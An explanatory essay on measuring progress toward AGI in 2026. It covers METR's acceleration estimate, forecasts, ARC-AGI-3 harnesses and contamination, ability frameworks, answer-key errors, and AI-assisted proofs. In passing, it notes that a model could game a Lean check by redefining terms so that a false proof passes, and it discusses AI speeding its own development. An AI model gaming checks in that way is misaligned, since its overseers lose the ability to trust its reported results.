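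Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR calls that number very uncertain. If progress now runs at twice the old rate, it would run at about 1.2 times the old rate without this use of AI. Anthropic's employees mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence.

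Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

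The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the speed-up itself. He points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. According to 80,000 Hours, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast if the analysis allows for such a jump. But a one-off jump should matter less as newer models extend the trend line, and the estimated speed-up has instead risen, from 1.7 times in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9 times when METR added newer, unreleased models.

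The cause is harder to settle. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into building a model. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, though, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting it cuts AI's share to less than half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

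labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and Anthropic doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. Doubling effective labour alone would increase progress by only 46%.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, but they leave open how much came from AI. These explanations overlap with METR's, since Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more computing power. Whether AI gets credit for that purchase is partly a matter of accounting, but it matters for forecasts because a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can copy software.

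Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR lists reasons to think the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The rate of progress at the public frontier has not doubled. If the best public score had started rising at 30 points a year in October 2025, Astra would have reached about 180 rather than the actual 167. The unreleased models could be ahead of that frontier, so this doesn't refute METR, but it is a reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

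Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to this number. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2.

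### From a trend to a date

To get a date for AGI from the index, a forecaster has to choose a score that would count as AGI and a rate of progress toward it. Ho and colleagues extended the trend line without choosing a score. At 0.55 units a year, their average rate over the whole period, the frontier would reach about 4.4 units, or roughly 192 ECI points, in October 2028. Their formula converts that to a time horizon of about 1,900 hours, close to a working year.

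Astra is 25 points short of that level. Models would reach it in mid-2028 at 14 points a year, or in mid-2027 at twice that rate. A difference of about a year matters a lot for a company's plans, but it is small next to the decades that separate published AGI forecasts.

Forecasts that assume the acceleration compounds give much earlier dates. Suppose AI helps Anthropic make two years of progress in one year, and with the resulting better models the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, however many steps there are. Under steady growth, doubling the distance to AGI doubles the wait, but under compounding acceleration the wait hardly changes. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, depends on this compounding.

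The assumption could fail if computing power, data or new ideas ran short. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident. Even without bottlenecks that year, each step might not take half as long as the one before.

Some researchers have nonetheless changed their forecasts substantially. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and concluded that near-full automation of that research is plausible by the end of 2027.

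Broader groups of forecasters give later dates. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, has questions on two milestones. "Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on school maths and play an old video game, among other things. The "first general AI system" must also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

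| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
| Todd | near-full automation of Anthropic's research | plausibly by the end of 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, by the institute's definition | median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
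| Experts | AGI, by the institute's definition | median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The forecasts in the last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they look earlier than they are. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The definitions explain part of the spread. The institute's standard covers every occupation, so AI could do most office work for years before meeting it. On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder test is four years later. But definitions can't explain the whole spread, because superintelligence is a higher bar than any of the others and Shlegeris gives it a substantial chance of arriving by an earlier date. He expects AI to speed up its own development. Someone who expects a bottleneck to stall this could accept every benchmark score and still forecast 2050. The institute's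 survey also closed about six months before METR's report, so its panel couldn't take the report into account.

### How earlier forecasts fared

None of these AGI dates has come due, so only shorter-term forecasts about benchmarks and the pace of research can be checked. Most of those predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Ho and colleagues found that a line drawn through the data in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, and they think this is probably because of the rise of reasoning models. Astra scored 167 when it came out. Extending their 0.55-unit trend from GPT-5 would have predicted a frontier score of about 164 by then, and the faster rate since April 2024 would have predicted about 168.

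People in the field made a larger error in predicting how much AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to the newsletter thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. The Forecasting Research Institute has said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

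The AI Futures Project has a more mixed record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI doubling the pace of research in early 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, that happened a few months earlier. The scenario also had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months, but METR's reported figure for Astra is about a week.

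## The case for testing general intelligence directly

Time horizons and capability indexes are indirect measures of progress toward AGI, based on particular skills, mostly in software, maths and science. Some researchers prefer to define general intelligence and then test for it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is the ability to learn unfamiliar things efficiently. Others draw on human psychological testing and treat it as a collection of abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception, all of which an AGI would need.

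Both approaches compare AI with people on the same tasks, so unlike a capability index, they can give some idea of how far AI is from human level.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set out his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that great skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or write the solution into the program. Intelligence, for him, is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. In much simplified form, his measure is an average, over many tasks, of

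generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. The first has shown more intelligence by this measure, unless she already knew a nearly identical game, which would explain part of the difference.

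Nobody can calculate this ratio for a large language model, because its prior knowledge includes much of the internet. Chollet therefore designed puzzles for which that knowledge should be useless. They require only concepts that children have by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and each includes very few examples to learn from.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains these tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an AGI as a system that could learn anything a person can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can".

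### The grid puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. A rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result.

In a made-up example, the first pair of grids shows three blue shapes on a black background, and the largest, at the top, turns red in the second grid. In the next pair, the largest of five shapes turns red, but it is at the bottom, so the rule can't be "the top shape turns red". The solver then gets a grid with six shapes and must redraw it with the largest in red and everything else unchanged.

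ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its rules take several steps. For example, the largest shape might turn red if it has a hole and flip over if it doesn't. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first set.

AI systems did badly at ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models barely helped. Scores rose only with the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, in late 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

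The foundation treats scores like these with some caution. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, which leaves the model little to learn when it takes the real test. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Those are the correct colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, so the model had evidently met such puzzles in training. This doesn't show that it had seen the private answers, but familiarity with the format undermines a test of how well a system handles new things.

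### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. One game is something like a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover the walls, guards and exit by moving around.

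Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts a small risk that they leak. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics so that practice on the public set helps less.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people can solve each game, not that the average person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered including a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It tested 414 candidates on 486 people to select its 135 games.

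The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes before each one. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then, for an AI that is slower than people,

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 40 actions, an AI that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 64%, and one that takes 80 actions scores 25%. An AI that beats the baseline can score above 100%, up to a cap of 115%. The harness stops a run at five times the baseline, here 200 actions, so an AI that finishes just before that limit scores about 4%.

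Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an AI matches people on levels 1 and 2, scores 64% on level 3 and 25% on level 4, and never finishes level 5, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 1.92 + 1)/15, or 39%, even though it completed four of the five levels.

The squaring lowers people's scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is to be expected. The baseline leaves out testers who gave up on a level, so a score of 100% represents a competent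 player who finishes everything, which is better than most people do.

### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model on its semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. On the same games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

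The earliest scores depended somewhat on the choice of human baseline. At launch the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The foundation has since adopted the easier median baseline. But the difference between a quarter and half of one percent is small compared with the rise to 62.7%.

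After GPT-5.6, Alberto pointed out, half as a joke about forecasters, that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. It happened sooner than that. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness on the day it was released.

The foundation had also expected that an AI might eventually solve the games but would still need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the same favourable harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra wrote itself compact notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. ARC Prize's staff now think that once a frontier model has grasped a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

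Astra is more efficient than people when efficiency is measured in moves, but it costs about 27 times as much per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Chollet's definition requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", and the number of moves is closer than money to what he meant by experience. Prices for a given level of ability also tend to fall, but an employer choosing between Astra and a person would still care about the cost.

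### What a harness may remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had recently solved open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI's staff examined the runs, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept only a record of Sol's actions with brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

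OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it off when the conversation gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and its official 7.8% from the harder semi-private games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes the two sets when it puts Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7%, slightly ahead of Sol, according to *Algebraic World Model* (2026). The table separates the two sets of games.

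| Model | Games | Official harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | public | 40.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The foundation had good reasons to be strict about harnesses. In early trials, researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 with a few public games in mind. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The people who built the harness had supplied much of the intelligence. As an extreme example, the foundation has published a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

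Results on the public games therefore need a lot of caution. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness in which the agents wrote programs to simulate each game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect results, but treats them as evidence only that the public set is saturated. GPT-5.5 and Sol both came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included material about the games.

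OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. Chollet accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model must decide what to write down for later. The Provider Adapter lets each model use its company's memory features.

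For Astra, those features mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra's score in the Standard harness was 35.2% with effort set to none but only 17.5% on the low setting, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

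TNW's headline is only half right, though. The adapter keeps the model's own thoughts and adds no strategy for the games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and 62.7% is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. TNW says the most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but those scores differ in both model and harness, so the gap exaggerates the improvement in the model.

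### Were the gains specific to these games?

A more serious doubt is that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the private ones. Opus 5 was the company's first model developed after the benchmark and its format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain.

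One way to check is to test the model on unfamiliar games from another source. Guanghan Ning maintains a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 was well ahead of the Fable-class models, which scored around 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

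Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with a model that had trained on data from the genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. The model probably got better at exploring unfamiliar games in general, and better still at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If so, the jump from 1.5% to 30.2% overstates the general improvement by an unknown amount.

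Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. A high Witness score for Astra would be more informative than another point on ARC-AGI-3, where it has almost no points left to gain.

### Is Astra an AGI?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and said it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The figure spread as evidence that AGI had arrived, which is why TNW called it "OpenAI's AGI number". ARC Prize verified the score and called it a major milestone and a step change in ability, but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

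The foundation's caution follows from its definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to acquire *any* skill that a person can. These games test only a small sample of those skills. They have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, and people can usually finish one within 20 minutes. Nothing in them resembles learning a trade over a year or working out what a difficult client wants. To beat the test, the foundation's paper also requires human efficiency across all the private games, but Astra's published score covers only the semi-private half.

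The foundation warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, and it says openly that the gap it measures changes over time. Still, planning a fourth test after success on the first three can look like moving the goalposts. The reasoning behind the tests is sound but limited. If ordinary people can pass a test and an AI can't, the AI isn't yet an AGI by Chollet's definition, but a pass shows only that this particular gap has closed, and there may be others.

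But the argument depends on identifiable gaps. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still placed machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Eight months later, Astra was adapting to new games in fewer moves than people. ARC Prize is considering recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation for its next benchmarks, but these would not suit its old method well. Few members of the public could demonstrate either one in a testing centre, so an AI's failure would no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

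### A report card with ten subjects

Games that last a few minutes don't test much of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover the rest. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate.

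The list has ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, so a system that reaches the adult standard in all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored close to zero for storing long-term memories. They could use information from the current conversation, but they couldn't retain what they learned afterwards, as a new employee would.

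The total score depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. Assuming GPT-5 scores exactly zero for memory storage, its 57 points all come from the other nine abilities, which are worth 90 points. Leaving memory storage out would therefore raise its score to 63%. Making memory storage worth 30 points instead of 10, with the other nine sharing the remaining 70 equally, would lower it to 44%. The list of abilities comes from psychology, which gives no reason to prefer any of these totals.

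A larger problem is that an average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 9 out of 10 in all ten abilities gets 90%, and so does one that scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in storing memories. The first would be like a slightly limited adult, but the second would need a briefing on every client every morning and couldn't do most jobs without help. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing such a system to a person with amnesia.

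Another way to combine the scores is a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The first system still gets 90%, but the second gets zero because it has a zero among its scores. This reflects the idea that an AGI needs every ability, but it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero and hide all the progress between them. No single number works well both for tracking progress, where an average is better, and for deciding whether a system is an AGI, where the lowest score is better.

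### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 gives a system a profile of ten scores instead of a total, so a missing ability is easy to see. Burnell and colleagues use their own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The score for each faculty is the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms.

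They want private tasks that each isolate one faculty, and an outside party to check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can by itself raise or lower scores. They think earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare AI with people rigorously enough.

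A profile still needs a rule for what counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as one likely to do well in many real situations. This is a considerably higher bar than average human ability. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The actual share is larger because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but most adults would still fall short in at least one. A definition of AGI that most adults fail is a strange way to define human level, though it may be reasonable for predicting economic effects, since a company employs many people with different strengths.

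The framework's main weakness is that nobody can yet apply it in full. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them, and the team is working with academics to build private tests. The totals from Hendrycks and colleagues are real measurements, but they predate every 2026 model.

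Astra would presumably score far above GPT-5 on on-the-spot reasoning, given how it did in the games. Its memory score is harder to guess. Compaction let it carry a lesson from the first level of a game to the last, the kind of help that tripled Sol's score. But keeping a summary of one game falls far short of remembering a colleague's explanation a month later.

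## Testing for superintelligence with expert exams and unsolved problems

Tests that compare AI with ordinary adults can't identify a superintelligence, which would have to exceed the best human experts. Harder exams only partly solve this problem, because experts write the answer keys. Suppose a chemistry professor writes 100 questions and gets three of the answers wrong. A model that shares the professor's knowledge and mistakes scores 100%, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, no matter how far its knowledge exceeds the professor's.

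Designers of reasoning benchmarks usually choose text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours, and they assume that experts will do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this approach obsolete and argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these four features. Mathematicians have gone furthest in giving up the assumption about experts, by testing AI on problems that nobody has solved.

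### Exams with an answer key

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, attempted to be the hardest possible conventional exam. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions. The organisers tested each candidate question on the then-leading models, dropped those the models could answer, and sent the rest to expert reviewers. The best models scored under 10% at the exam's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 37% in November 2025, and later models have scored higher.

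Scores started low partly because the filter removed questions that existing models could answer. The filter also tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. If 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answers in the key, and models can solve 60% of the other 950, the filter removes 570 sound questions but keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because correct responses to those are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to almost 12%, and reviewers have to catch them. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. If 10% of a key is wrong, a score of 98% suggests that a model has memorised the key.

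The exam's creators caution that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence" (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026).

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original maths problems, has had similar trouble with its answer key. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has problems that can take a specialist several days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. By the time the corrected version came out in June, that share had risen to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, two of them public.

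| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The first and last figures come from henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The January score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June scores come from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

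The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. A score of 5% means two or three problems solved. Even if the best model of July 2025 had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have scored only about 35% on the 41 private problems in the new version. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41, and it later solved the remaining one, which no AI had solved before. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for some suspicion about its own models' scores, but Anthropic's 88% is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

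Tier 4 is now saturated. It can show that Astra matches the specialists who wrote the problems, but not whether Astra is better than they are.

### Tests without a known answer

If a problem is really open, a model that solves it has done something no expert had done. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

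Real solutions followed within months, but it was difficult to tell from announcements alone how good AI had become. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether an expert user supplied important ideas. The benchmark fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

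The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few standard axioms, and results already proved. Another program, Comparator, checks that the model has proved the right statement. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime number" so that no number qualified, and then "prove" almost anything about primes. A disproof also counts as a solution, so a model can still solve a problem if the conjecture is false.

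Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these, the first problem on Bloom's list, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} meet this condition, but the second has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers the maximum could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be less than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

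Spending more helped only a little. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Astra solved its two original problems in all ten attempts at them, but it made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none, so most of the 68 problems were out of its reach under these conditions.

The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument but fail to translate it into Lean. In May, OpenAI solved another Erdős problem, on unit distances, in 18 pages of English. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to formalise a deep result that the English paper could cite.

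Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October. A single OpenAI release had solved many of them. That is rapid progress on problems chosen for their difficulty, but it isn't a score of 25%, because the total combines everyone's attempts with no common budget.

### The claims of autumn 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A singularity here is a case where the equations predict infinite speed. Whether such cases exist is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians have confidence in the result because it was checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

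However, a Lean check verifies only the statement in the file. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof is narrower than the claim OpenAI announced. The check also cannot establish who had the ideas. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their approach, which OpenAI denies.

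In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the number of problems posed at roughly 4,000, so about 9% led to something OpenAI considered worth publishing. Knowing how many problems were posed addresses one of Tao's complaints. When OpenAI announced ten major results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said only that the company had tried other problems without success, Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

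The October results need much more checking than the Navier–Stokes proof. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The outside mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the findings. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, which also quotes Sutherland.

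Then on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood cases, every point where a certain function equals zero lies on a single line. If so, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read.

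Nobody has to read them all to know that the theorem is true. The hypothesis has a short statement, which was already in Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks by Lean's kernel and several independent programs, two of which have been formally proved to reject every incorrect proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day. Sutherland, who had been very sceptical in October, published his own checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An error would now have to be in those axioms or in several separate checkers at once.

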